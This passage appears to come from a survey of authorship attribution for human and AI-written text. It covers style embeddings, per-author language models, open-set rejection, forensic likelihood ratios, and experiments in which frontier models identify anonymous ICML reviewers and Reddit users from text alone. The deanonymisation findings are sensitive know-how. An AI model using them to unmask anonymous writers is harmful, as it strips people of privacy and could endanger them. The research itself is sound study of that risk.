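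On TuringBench's 19 generators and one human class, the method reached an F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.81 for a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The gain is modest, and training used about 112,000 texts, so the result isn't evidence about small samples. Removing the family-level loss lowered average recall in AI-text detection by about one percentage point. The paper doesn't report how much that loss helps identify which model wrote a text.

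The first row of the table is a problem for a mixed list because it trains the network to place Ana's and Ben's texts together, which removes the differences needed to tell them apart. The remedy would be to add a second loss for people, like Claude's, that trains the network to place Ben's texts closer to each other than to anyone else's. *FAID* (2025), a successor, partly does this by grouping human texts by writing style. It also adds a category for texts written by a person and a model together, but it still aims to classify types of text rather than name individuals.

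### One language model per writer

A language model predicts each token from the ones before it. A model trained on Ben's columns should therefore predict a new column by Ben better than a model trained on Ana's does. The usual score is cross-entropy, the average surprise per token:

H_w(x) = −(1/T) Σ log p_w(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where T is the number of tokens in text x and p_w is the probability from writer w's model. The writer with the lowest score wins. Many papers report perplexity instead, which is exp(H_w) and gives the same ranking.

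Small differences per token add up quickly. If Ana's model has an average loss of 3.00 nats per token on a 500-token text and Ben's has 3.05, the log odds in Ana's favour are 500 × 0.05 = 25, or about 70 billion to one. As with the Federalist Papers, nobody should take such odds literally, because both models describe their writers' prose imperfectly.

Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, tried the method on eight novelists, including Jane Austen, Mark Twain and H. G. Wells. For each novelist, they trained a small version of GPT-2 from scratch on 643,041 tokens and kept one book back for testing. They repeated this ten times with different selections. In every case, the author's own model predicted the unseen book best.

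Stropkay and colleagues also applied the method to the fifteenth Oz book, which first appeared under L. Frank Baum's name but is now attributed by scholars to Ruth Plumly Thompson. Thompson's model predicted the text better than Baum's did. To check that the models hadn't merely learned the vocabulary of Oz, they tested them on one book by each author that was not set in Oz, and the method attributed both correctly.

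Further experiments removed part of the text before training. The models reliably learned the author's patterns for six of the eight novelists with only content words left, for five with only function words, and for three with only parts of speech, such as "noun" or "verb". Style in this sense therefore includes a writer's subject matter as well as the grammatical words that Mosteller and Wallace relied on.

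The perfect score comes from an easy test, with eight candidates, whole books to identify and several novels' worth of training text per person. Few suspects have written that much. Fine-tuning a model already trained on English requires less text from each person. *Authorial Language Models For AI Authorship Verification* (Huang and Grieve, 2024) reports that this approach had earlier beaten n-gram, BERT and compression methods on a standard set of blogs by 50 people, and nearly matched the best of them on news stories by 50 people.

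Their 2024 paper applied the same idea to models, in a competition called PAN. They fine-tuned 13 copies of GPT-2, each on news articles by a different language model, including versions of Llama and GPT-4. The paper reports 1,087 machine-written articles but doesn't make clear whether that is the total or the number per model, so they trained each copy on either about 67 articles or about 870.

Entrants in the competition had to tell which text in a pair was written by a human and which by a machine. A classifier did this using the 13 perplexities of each text. It scored 0.979, slightly ahead of the best baseline at 0.965. Across nine altered versions of the test, which included translated and disguised texts, its median score was 0.935, but on the hardest version it fell to 0.295. It finished 17th of 30 overall. The 13 scores could also have been used to identify the model behind each text,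 but that wasn't part of the competition.

On a mixed list, this method would have a problem that style embeddings largely avoid. A language model trained on ten thousand texts by Claude will probably predict all English better than one trained on Ben's two columns, so the method could attribute Ben's texts to Claude. Stropkay and colleagues prevented this by giving every author the same amount of training text, but limiting Claude to two samples would waste its main advantage, the amount of text available. *The Topic Confusion Task* (2021) describes another solution, which is to adjust each model's score by its average on a separate set of texts. A candidate then wins only if its model predicts the disputed text unusually well compared with how it predicts other texts. The method is also hard to scale, because a list of 10,000 people needs 10,000 trained models.

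### Showing samples to a language model

A large language model can also compare samples directly, with no training for the task. Hu and colleagues (2024), whose work Mikros reviews, treat the comparison as a problem in probability. For each candidate w, the language model estimates how probable it is that the disputed text x goes with a sample s_w of that candidate's writing. Bayes' rule then turns these estimates into a probability for each candidate:

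P(w | x) = P(w) P(x | s_w) / Σ_v P(v) P(x | s_v).

P(w) is the probability, before considering the style, that w was the writer, and the sum runs over all candidates v. An investigator with other evidence against Ben can include it in P(w). This method, mentioned earlier, was about 85% accurate using Llama 3 70B and one sample from each of ten authors, all of them people.

Putting every candidate's samples into one prompt limits the number of candidates. When *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (2024) tested ten candidates, the texts were too long for Llama 2, which could process only about 4,000 tokens. The tournament mentioned earlier avoids this by comparing a few candidates at a time. In *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025), Choi, Tan and colleagues had one file of C++ code from each of 500 programmers. They divided the programmers into groups of up to 12, showed the language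 model the disputed code with one group's samples at a time, and asked which sample was most similar. They then divided the 42 winners into four groups and compared the winners of those groups in a final prompt. This takes 47 prompts for each disputed file.

| True author still in contention | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After the groups of 500 | 92% | 91% |
| After the groups of 42 | 79% | 77% |
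| After the final | 65% | 66% |

Guessing would be right 0.2% of the time. Gemini kept 92% of the true authors in the first round, 86% of the remaining ones in the second and 82% in the final. The rounds get harder because the remaining programmers all write code similar to the disputed file. The best accuracy on Java code from 686 programmers was 69%.

The candidates were human programmers, but AI may have written some of their code. The code dates from May to October 2024, when many programmers already used AI assistants, and choosing projects with a single human contributor doesn't rule out AI help. If a programmer's sample and disputed file came from the same project, shared variable names would have made the match easier.

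In smaller tests with three to ten candidates, Choi and colleagues gave the models one, two or three samples per author and found that more samples didn't consistently help. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (2026), which compares style descriptions written by language models with embeddings, also used one blog post per author and suggests trying several.

### Giving the model measurements

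*Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 was unreliable when it simply read pairs of news articles, because it kept finding large differences in style between articles by the same journalist. The paper's method, SALA, measures the style first. Software computes features such as average sentence length, punctuation and the share of words used only once, and GPT-4.1 adds judgements of tone and a short description of the style. GPT-4.1 then receives the figures for both sides of the comparison and estimates how likely it is that the same person wrote both.

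In the main test, half of the articles were by the journalists under investigation and half by others. The method had to pick out the articles by these journalists and identify who wrote each one. The table shows F1 scores.

| Samples per journalist | SALA, one journalist | SALA, three journalists | Reading without measurements, one journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| 200 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
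| 500 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.68 |

The gains level off around 300 samples, which is far more than most people have published. With ten journalists, F1 was only 0.36. When SALA searched a large database for the writer, its first choice was right for 7.8% of articles, although the search step put the true author on a shortlist of 100 in 93% of cases. Most of the failures therefore came from the comparison step.

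That suggests a dozen measurements lose much of what distinguishes one writer from another. With only 16 reviews per person, LUAR ranked the right person in the top eight out of 35,000. News articles are a harder test, since editors make them more uniform and journalists on one paper cover the same events, but the gap in results is large. Zhang and Zhang compared SALA with general-purpose embeddings, which scored no better than 0.50 for one journalist. Those embeddings mostly capture subject matter, so the comparison doesn't count against LUAR.

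### Style embedding or prompted judge?

Abbas (2025), in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, made a fairer comparison using 600 passages of about 500 words, 100 from each of six genres. Each passage had two continuations, the author's own and one that GPT-4o or Llama 70B wrote with instructions to keep the style. The methods had to pick the author's. Wegmann and colleagues' style embedding picked the continuation closer to the original passage, while GPT-4o read all three texts and chose between the continuations.

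This resembles attribution with two candidates, the author and a model, using one sample from the author and none from the model. The table shows accuracy, and guessing would give 50%.

| Genre | Embedding, GPT-4o text | Judge, GPT-4o text | Embedding, Llama text | Judge, Llama text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 70% | 96% | 67% | 100% |
| Academic | 55% | 73% | 55% | 87% |
| TV and film scripts | 95% | 68% | 88% | 91% |
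| News | 84% | 67% | 88% | 85% |
| Blogs | 85% | 69% | 85% | 95% |
| Podcast transcripts | 100% | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 82% | 68% | 81% | 85% |

The judge did much worse when the imitation was written by GPT-4o, which was also the judge model. On podcasts, it chose GPT-4o's imitation over the real speaker's words two times in three. The embedding did almost equally well against both models, but it was barely better than guessing on academic prose, where house style leaves little room for personal habits.

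The two methods fail on different genres, so combining them should help. Based on the GPT-4o results alone, an investigator might choose to use the judge for fiction and academic prose and the embedding for everything else. Applied to the Llama texts, that rule would be right 91% of the time, compared with 85% for the judge alone. This is only a partial check, because the human passages are the same in both halves of the test. GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one might not share its weakness on transcripts.

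### HIATUS and the missing joint test

The US government has funded some of this work. IARPA, the research arm of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), launched the HIATUS programme (Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure) in September 2022, according to ODNI's *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* (2022). Defense One (2022) described the programme's goal as systems that can identify "who, or what" wrote a text, and Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for linguistic fingerprints* reported that the call for proposals covered both human-written and machine-written documents.

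HIATUS also funds tools that hide authorship, to protect people whose writing could put them in danger. IARPA regards attribution and privacy as parts of the same problem, since both depend on knowing which features stay constant in a person's writing. According to IARPA (2025), the data it has collected for the programme are documents in English, Arabic, Chinese and Russian.

The programme supported both the 2024 study by Rivera Soto and colleagues and the PAN entry by Huang and Grieve. Each showed that a method developed to tell people apart also works on models, but neither tested its method on a list that included both named people and named models. Huang and Grieve's approach had by then produced language models for 50 bloggers and for 13 LLMs. In principle, these could form a single list of 63 candidates, with each text attributed to the candidate with the lowest adjusted score. But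 the bloggers and the LLMs wrote in different genres, so a fair test would first need blog posts from all 13 LLMs, which are easier to get than samples from people.

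## How can a system tell that none of its candidates wrote the text?

A list of 50 bloggers and 13 language models would leave out almost everyone who writes, and labs release models so often that the list would soon be out of date. A closed-set classifier converts its scores into probabilities that add up to 1 across the candidates, then picks the most probable one, even if none of them wrote the text.

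Suppose the magazine's editor hadn't thought of Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote the film review. Of the three remaining suspects, Ben has the highest cosine similarity with the review, at 0.64, just ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.62. A classifier that turns these similarities into probabilities using the constant from LUAR's training (τ = 0.01) would give Ben more than 80%. That probability only compares Ben with the other two suspects, so it can be high even when the review isn't much like his writing. His similarity of 0.64 is far below the 0.95 that Claude would have scored.

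### Setting a threshold

The usual remedy is to accept the best match only if it is good enough. Erlygin and Zaytsev (2026), in *Uncertainty Estimation for the Open-Set Text Classification systems*, describe the standard rule. With the disputed text's embedding u and each writer's centroid c_w scaled to length 1, the acceptance score is

s(x) = max_w (c_w · u).

The method attributes the text to the writer with the highest score if s(x) is at least a chosen threshold θ, and otherwise returns "none of these". With θ = 0.9, the magazine's method would attribute the text to Claude if Claude is on the list, and to nobody if Claude is missing.

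Such a method can make three kinds of error:

- False acceptance: naming a candidate when an outsider wrote the text.
- False rejection: answering "none of these" when a candidate wrote it.
- Misidentification: naming the wrong candidate.

Raising θ reduces false acceptances and misidentifications but increases false rejections, for example when a writer takes up an unusual subject. The right value of θ depends on how serious each kind of error is.

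Longer candidate lists need higher thresholds. Suppose a text that none of the candidates wrote has a 1% chance of passing the threshold for any one of them. If the candidates are independent, the chance that it passes for at least one of N candidates is 1 − 0.99^N, or about 4% with four candidates and 63% with 100.

*Open Set Authorship Attribution toward Demystifying Victorian Periodicals* (2019) shows the trade-off for human authors. Its method rejected 294 of 365 texts by writers who weren't among the known authors, but wrongly attributed the other 71 to known authors. It also rejected two of three articles by Charles Dickens, a known author, though it would have attributed all three to him without the option to reject.

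*Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) describes two alternatives to a threshold. One is to train a classifier with an extra "none of the alternatives" answer, and the other is to use verification to check each candidate separately. The extra answer requires examples of writing by people or models outside the candidate set, which can't include text from models that don't exist yet.

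A system can also pass doubtful cases to a person. Erlygin and Zaytsev adapted a method from face recognition that estimates how likely each decision is to be wrong, whether it names a writer or rejects the text. On a benchmark of human authors, it scored 0.51 at picking out the errors, compared with 0.15 for a simpler method, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. However, at the setting used for that result, the system accepted half of the texts by unknown writers.

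### Ten models that write books

*Who Wrote the Book?* (Shetty, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces GhostWriteBench, a dataset for testing whether attribution methods can reject text from models they haven't seen. It contains 325 books, averaging 49,000 words, by ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each book, the model first wrote an outline for a given genre and century, with extracts from real books on Project Gutenberg as examples. It then wrote the book in segments, using the outline, the previous segment and a running summary.

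The researchers left out one model at a time and trained each attribution method on the other nine. A method handled a book by the missing model correctly only if it attributed the book to none of the nine. The researchers set each method's threshold using a few extra books by known models and kept it the same in every test, since an investigator wouldn't know in advance whether a book's author was among the candidates.

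### How TRACE works

Shetty and colleagues also proposed TRACE (Transition-based Representation for Authorship Classification and Evaluation), which uses the smallest version of GPT-2 to measure how predictable a book is from one point to the next.

GPT-2 reads the book and, at each point, gives every possible next token a probability p. The entropy of these probabilities is

e = −Σ p log p.

The entropy is close to zero after "the United States of", where nearly all the probability falls on "America", and higher after "She opened the", where many words are plausible. If GPT-2 gave four words a probability of 25% each, the entropy would be log 4, or about 1.39. If it gave one word 97% and three others 1% each, the entropy would be about 0.17.

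TRACE then pairs each entropy with the next. A passage with entropies of 0.2, 1.4, 5.1 and 0.9 gives the pairs (0.2, 1.4), (1.4, 5.1) and (5.1, 0.9). Each pair is plotted as a point, and a book yields tens of thousands of them. TRACE smooths these points into a density on a 50 × 50 grid, which serves as the book's fingerprint. The grid shows, for example, how often a very predictable place in the text follows a very unpredictable one.

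To compare two fingerprints, A and B, TRACE treats each as a probability distribution and calculates the Jensen-Shannon distance:

JS(A, B) = √[ ½ D(A‖M) + ½ D(B‖M) ], where M = (A + B)/2 and D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q).

The distance is 0 for identical grids and 1 for grids that don't overlap at all. For example, the two-cell grids A = (0.8, 0.2) and B = (0.6, 0.4) have the average M = (0.7, 0.3). D is 0.037 for A and 0.033 for B, and the distance is about 0.19.

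TRACE keeps one fingerprint for each training book. It attributes a new book to the model behind the most similar fingerprint, or to none of the models if even that fingerprint isn't similar enough. Adding a model requires only fingerprints of its books. But TRACE needs about 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 words, to reach its full accuracy, so it wouldn't suit short texts such as film reviews or threatening letters.

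### How well the methods rejected unseen models

The table shows macro-F1. "Entropy-JS" is the version of TRACE described above, and "Entropy-Norm" compares the shapes of the two density surfaces instead.

| Method | Known models, 10–35 books each | Unseen models, 10–35 books each | Known models, 3–5 books each | Unseen models, 3–5 books each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-grams | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
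| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| DeTeCtive | 0.95 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| TRACE, Entropy-JS | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| TRACE, Entropy-Norm | 0.96 | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

With many training books, every method scored above 0.9 on known models and much lower on unseen ones. DeTeCtive, which learns similarities between models and between model families, fell from 0.95 to 0.49, and Entropy-JS fell from 0.91 to 0.58. Scores fell less on new genres, where DeTeCtive scored 0.85 and Entropy-JS 0.82. With only three to five books per model, the methods were much worse at naming known models, though n-grams and Entropy-Norm did somewhat better at rejecting unseen ones.

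TRACE's lead over DeTeCtive on unseen models is uncertain because both methods' scores varied by about 0.2 when the researchers repeated the experiment with three random divisions of the models.

The n-gram result probably reflects the threshold more than the n-grams themselves. Shetty and colleagues also measured how well each method's confidence scores separate known models from unseen ones, independent of any threshold. Given one book of each kind, n-grams gave the known model's book the higher score 90% of the time, compared with 92% for TRACE and 81% for DeTeCtive. N-grams therefore separated the two kinds almost as well as TRACE, but their thresholds varied from 0.40 to 0.75 across the three divisions, while those for Entropy-JS stayed between 0.93 and 0.95.

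Some models were much harder to reject than others. Entropy-JS scored 0.98 or more on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek, which had no close relatives among the other nine models, but only 0.17 and 0.22 on the two Qwen models, which are closely related to each other. Close relatives don't account for all the low scores, since Entropy-JS scored only about 0.3 on Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6, which had none.

Shetty and colleagues also counted how often a method named another model from the missing model's family, such as GPT-5.1 for a book by GPT-4.1. With few training books, fine-tuned BERT scored 0.55 when they counted such answers as correct, compared with 0.04 when only rejection was correct. With more training books, it scored only 0.09 when they counted such answers as correct, so confusion within families doesn't explain most of the errors in that setting.

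### Rejecting people without naming them

The researchers also tested the methods on Project Gutenberg books by ten human authors who were not in the training data. Both entropy-based versions of TRACE scored a perfect 1.00 at rejecting these books, while N-grams scored 0.48 and DeTeCtive 0.16.

This test is AI-text detection, because the answer "none of these models" doesn't identify which of the ten people wrote a book. TRACE could also store fingerprints of people's books, but the test didn't try to tell the ten authors apart. The sample is small, and if there was one book per author, ten correct rejections would be consistent with a true error rate of up to about 26%.

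The age of the books may have made the test easier. Gutenberg's books are mostly old, and GPT-2 learned from web pages, so old-fashioned prose could produce unusual entropy patterns whoever wrote it. The researchers reduced this problem by giving the models extracts from Gutenberg books and asking for stories set in the same centuries. But they also told the models to write in their own style, and a story set in an earlier century can still read as modern prose.

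Human books were somewhat harder for a larger version of GPT-2 to predict than most of the models' books. Their perplexity was 31, compared with an average of about 27 for the ten models, though three models scored higher, up to 41. Older prose was therefore not unusually unpredictable overall, but TRACE measures changes in predictability, which could still set it apart. Formatting could matter too, because Gutenberg's plain-text files break lines about every 70 characters, which would affect GPT-2's predictions unless someone removed the breaks. Recent novels formatted like the models' books would make a better test.

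### A threshold can fail in new conditions

*MultiGhostBench* (Greco, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found a different ranking, so TRACE's advantage in the first study does not hold in general. The follow-up tested 928 books by five models in six languages, again leaving out one model at a time. In English, with plenty of training books, n-grams scored 0.98 on unseen models, ahead of Entropy-JS at 0.73 and DeTeCtive at 0.68. In Italian, Entropy-JS fell from 0.81 on known models to 0.05 on unseen ones.

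The n-gram results also show what a threshold costs. The table gives macro-F1 with plenty of training books, ordered by threshold.

| Language | Threshold | Known models, no threshold | Known models, with threshold | Unseen models, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| English | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Chinese | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| German | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
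| Italian | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Spanish | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

The three highest thresholds gave almost perfect scores on unseen models, but they rejected some books that the method would otherwise have attributed correctly. The lowest threshold did not reduce accuracy on known models, but it let through more books by unseen ones. There was almost no trade-off for English, which suggests that a well-placed threshold can sometimes reject books by unseen models while keeping the correct attributions.

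A threshold set in one language can be useless in another. An n-gram classifier trained on Italian books scored 0.96 on English books by the same models when it had to name one of the candidates, but 0 when it used the threshold from the Italian books. Greco and colleagues conclude that the signals n-grams capture don't transfer reliably between languages, though in this case the ranking of candidates transferred well and only the confidence levels didn't. An investigator who sets a threshold on essays and applies it to text messages could have the same problem.

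### What a likelihood ratio means

A threshold turns the evidence into a yes or no, but a court also needs to know how strong the evidence is. According to Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, the accepted standard across forensic science is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | the suspect wrote the text) / P(evidence | someone else wrote it).

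A ratio of 1,000 means that the observed similarity is 1,000 times more probable if the suspect wrote the text than if someone else did. It doesn't mean that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely than not to be the writer, because that also depends on how many other people could have written it. If N people are equally likely before anyone examines the style, the probability that the suspect is the writer becomes

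P = LR / (LR + N − 1).

| Possible writers | Probability with a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% |
| 20 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

Evidence that is nearly conclusive among 20 colleagues is weak among 10,000 strangers. N has to include everyone who could have written the text, including people the investigator didn't list. If any of 10,000 readers could have written the magazine's review, a ratio of 1,000 for Ben still makes him unlikely to be the author, even if he is far ahead of the other suspects.

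The probabilities are higher for models than for human authors. If 40 models are equally likely at the start, a likelihood ratio of 1,000 gives a 96% probability that the suspected model wrote the text. Some models are used much more than others, so an investigator should give them different starting probabilities.

Reporting a ratio also separates the linguist's job from the court's. The linguist assesses the language, and the court combines that assessment with evidence about motive, access and opportunity.

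### What forensic linguists require

An attribution method's raw score is rarely a likelihood ratio. LUAR's cosine of 0.8 shows that two texts are more alike than a pair scoring 0.6, but not how much more probable such a score is when the same person wrote both. Experts therefore calibrate the scores, usually with logistic regression:

log LR = α + β × score.

They estimate α and β from pairs of texts of known authorship, some by the same person and some by different people. Barlow and colleagues compare a well-calibrated method to a weather forecaster whose predictions of a 70% chance of rain come true 70% of the time.

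The pairs should resemble the case in genre, length and other conditions. This can be difficult with threatening letters, for instance, which are rare and hard to obtain. The expert also has to decide how closely the pairs must match the case, and an opposing expert can challenge that decision. Calibration for a model is easier in one respect, because an investigator can ask it for hundreds of letters on the right subject, but comparison texts by other possible writers are still hard to find.

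Experts then test the calibrated ratios on further pairs, using a measure called the log-likelihood-ratio cost:

C_llr = ½ [ average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs ].

Lower scores are better, and a method that always gives a ratio of 1, and so provides no information, scores 1. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply: a ratio of 1,000 adds only 0.001 to the average for a pair by the same author, but about 10 for a pair by different authors. Barlow and colleagues note that the field has no agreed value for a good score.

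They also propose a way to avoid the separate calibration step. They start with LambdaG, a method that compares how probable a text's grammar is under a model of the suspect's writing and under models of other people's, and then correct the result for length and repetition. Across 15 collections of human writing, the better of their two corrections beat logistic regression in about 45% of tests. It is therefore roughly as good and requires much less data, although LambdaG still needs a reference collection of other people's texts.

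In US federal courts, a judge decides whether expert evidence is reliable enough to admit. Under the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, the judge considers whether researchers have tested the method and published it for peer review, what its error rate is, what standards govern its use, and whether the relevant scientists accept it. A high benchmark score addresses only some of these factors, because a method's error rate on 49,000-word novels is a poor guide to its error rate on a text message.

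### Doubts about texts from the AI era

Much of this evidence assumes that a close match in style points to a particular person, and Mikros argues that language models weaken that assumption. A defence lawyer can now suggest that a model wrote or altered the disputed text. Models also make prose more uniform, so there may be fewer measurable differences between two people who use the same assistant.

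The likelihood ratio can accommodate this doubt if "someone else" includes models. Suppose a suspect's bland style gives a ratio of 1,000 against other people but only 20 against a model, whose writing is bland too. If there is a 10% chance that the alternative writer was a model, the ratio becomes

1 / (0.9/1,000 + 0.1/20) ≈ 170.

With 20 equally likely writers, the probability falls from 98% to 90%. The evidence is still useful, but an expert who compared the suspect only with other people would have overstated its strength almost sixfold.

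Some evidence suggests that forensic methods can cope with deliberate imitation. In Zeng and Nini (2026), *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, calibrated ratios mostly rejected GPT-4o's imitations of real people. This doesn't settle how the methods would perform when a suspect really did use a model.

Mikros also considers AI-text detectors unsuitable for high-stakes forensic work. Much of his evidence concerns tools from 2023 and 2024, and newer detectors make far fewer errors on ordinary prose. But researchers still haven't validated many methods on the short, noisy and partly AI-written texts common in casework, which is his other concern. For claims about which model wrote a text, he recommends specifying the version and updating the benchmarks continually, because an error rate measured on one version may not hold for the next.

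## Can a frontier model name the writer without a list of candidates?

Most of the methods so far can name only writers on the investigator's list. A frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, may not need a list, because its training data links many people's names to their writing. Desai and colleagues, who tested how well models can name other models, ran a similar test of how well they can name human writers.

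The researchers gave a model one text and asked who wrote it. The model had no web search, candidate names or writing samples, whereas Lermen and colleagues' system searched a pool of known accounts. The researchers asked for a best guess even when the model was unsure, with evidence and a confidence between 0 and 1. They sent nearly all requests through an API, a direct connection for programmers. In an early run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had quoted the user's email address when attributing a text the user had written.

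### Texts that the models had not seen

If a signed text is in a model's training data, the model could name the author from memory without recognising anything about the writing. Desai and colleagues therefore used only texts that were private or very recent.

Most of the private texts were reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. There were 15,136 of these reviews, written by 3,342 researchers. The conference never published them or revealed who wrote them. Another 398 reviews came from six volunteers, four of whom also co-wrote the paper.

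The recent texts all appeared after 22 September 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, so that model can't have trained on them. This is slightly less certain for Claude Fable 5.2, which came out about ten days after the researchers finished collecting the texts. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but a stated cutoff generally covers only the first stage of training. The researchers removed direct clues such as bylines and email addresses but kept citations to the writer's own work.

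| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5% | 48.8% | 37.7% | 22.3% |
| Volunteers' reviews | 398 | 56.0% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 9.3% |
| Published journal reviews | 1,559 | 21.4% | 15.2% | 16.9% | 13.0% |
| Papers on language technology | 120 | 46.2% | 34.7% | 31.7% | 22.5% |
| Stories and novel extracts | 206 | 32.0% | 19.9% | 18.7% | 22.8% |
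| Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1% | 16.8% | 10.0% | 5.2% |

For papers, naming any co-author counted as correct. The ICML scoring also accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names. With exact matching, Fable 5.2 would have scored 50.2%. Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 on every set, but it also ran at a higher reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before answering. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the only open model in the test, never exceeded 8%.

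The ICML result is the strongest evidence here that a model can recognise a person's writing, since no public source could have supplied the answers. But ICML reviewers are unusually easy to identify, because they publish papers under their own names in a field well covered online.

The low score on journal reviews is partly due to AI-written text. Pangram labelled about half the reviews as AI-generated, and Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for only 3.5% of these, compared with 45.4% of the reviews labelled human. It named the reviewer for 78% of the 90 reviews from *Nature* and its sister journals, whose reviewers tend to be prominent experts.

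### Who can be recognised

The often-quoted figure of 69% for Reddit applies only to the busiest accounts. The table groups comments by how many times the account had posted or commented in the same discussion group over a year.

| Posts and comments in the past year | Comments tested | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1–50 | 569 | 12.8% | 7.2% |
| 51–200 | 254 | 33.1% | 18.4% |
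| 201–500 | 223 | 53.6% | 29.0% |
| More than 500 | 165 | 68.9% | 36.0% |

Nearly half the comments came from accounts with 50 posts or fewer, and Fable 5.2 named the account for only 12% of those. It named 26% of the 860 users at least once. Even these figures may be too high for Reddit as a whole, because every comment had at least 200 words and the researchers had asked Claude to choose groups with many long posts. Accuracy varied by group, from 79% in one about C++ to 13% in one about anthropology.

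Fiction shows the same pattern. Fable 5.2 named the author for all 34 stories by writers with at least 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book-rating site, and for 4% of stories by writers with no profile there.

These measures stand in for how much of a person's writing a model has learned from, which outsiders can't check directly. Desai and colleagues found a better predictor by giving a model only a name or username and asking it to rate its familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0 and was right on 76% of reviews by those it rated 3, with accuracy rising steadily in between. When a Reddit account that Opus 5.5 identified is paired with one it didn't, the identified account has the higher familiarity rating 89% of the time. Comparing the accounts by posting activity alone gives 78%.

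A model can't produce a username it has never learned, so open-world attribution fails for people who have written little in public. An investigator who has samples of such a person's writing can still use a style embedding to recognise them.

Reasoning effort matters most for people the model has only a little information about. The table shows Fable 5.2's accuracy in a separate test of 442 Reddit comments.

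| Familiarity with the account | Low effort | Medium | High | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| A little | 8.0% | 6.7% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderate | 69.7% | 71.9% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| High | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

The second row covers only 19 accounts, so its exact figures are uncertain. Desai and colleagues compare the effect to a similar one on factual questions, where reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than well-known ones. Their main tests ran Fable 5.2 at high effort, so the results probably understate what it can do at maximum effort.

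Longer texts are easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the author of 13.8% of the 29 stories under 500 words and 43.3% of the 30 stories over 4,000. Fame may explain some of that gap, if well-known authors publish longer pieces. Among the volunteers' reviews, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 68% of ordinary reviews but only 31% of meta-reviews, which are short summaries of other people's reviews. Only two people wrote the meta-reviews, so this difference may partly reflect who wrote them, not just their length.

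### Style or subject matter?

Mosteller and Wallace relied mainly on function words, but a frontier model can use anything in the text. When Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a new story to Joyce Carol Oates, it cited her clipped, subjectless sentences and her themes. For a review in *Nature Sustainability*, its evidence included British spelling, a specialist view of whether economic growth makes people happier, and the reviewer's self-description as "primarily a wellbeing researcher".

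The clearest content clue is a citation to the writer's own work. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of the 106 journal reviews that contained one, compared with 17% of the other 1,453. Such citations are too rare to account for most of its correct answers. The 17% is low partly because many of the reviews were AI-generated. When the researchers left those out, Argon's accuracy on reviews without a self-citation rose from 12.5% to 24.6%. They didn't retest the same reviews with the self-citations removed, so the 80% may also reflect which reviewers cite themselves, since established experts have more work to cite.

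Another experiment tested how well a model could identify a paper's authors from knowledge of the field, without the full text. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers on language technology that Pangram had labelled human. They gave Opus 5.5 either five keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name one junior and one senior researcher who worked on the problem, telling it that they were not asking who wrote the paper. They then gave it the full text and asked for the most likely junior and senior authors.

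| Given to Opus 5.5 | Named at least one co-author |
|---|---|
| Five keywords | 12% |
| Title and abstract | 53% |
| Full text | 76% |

So for most of the papers it could identify, Opus 5.5 needed only a description of the research. The rise from 53% to 76%, about eight papers, can't be attributed to style alone, because the full text also contains methods, arguments and citations, and the researchers had changed the question.

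With reviews, however, Opus 5.5 named the reviewer 2.0% of the time from the title and abstract of the paper under review, compared with 28.4% from the review itself. Many experts could have reviewed any given paper, so knowing its topic does little to identify the reviewer. But a review also reflects its writer's opinions and expertise, so this comparison doesn't isolate style.

Content appears to matter a great deal. On the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 was right more often when its explanation mentioned references to earlier research or technical reasoning, and less often when it mentioned the review's structure. When another model rewrites a text, which changes its style more than its content, accuracy falls but remains well above zero.

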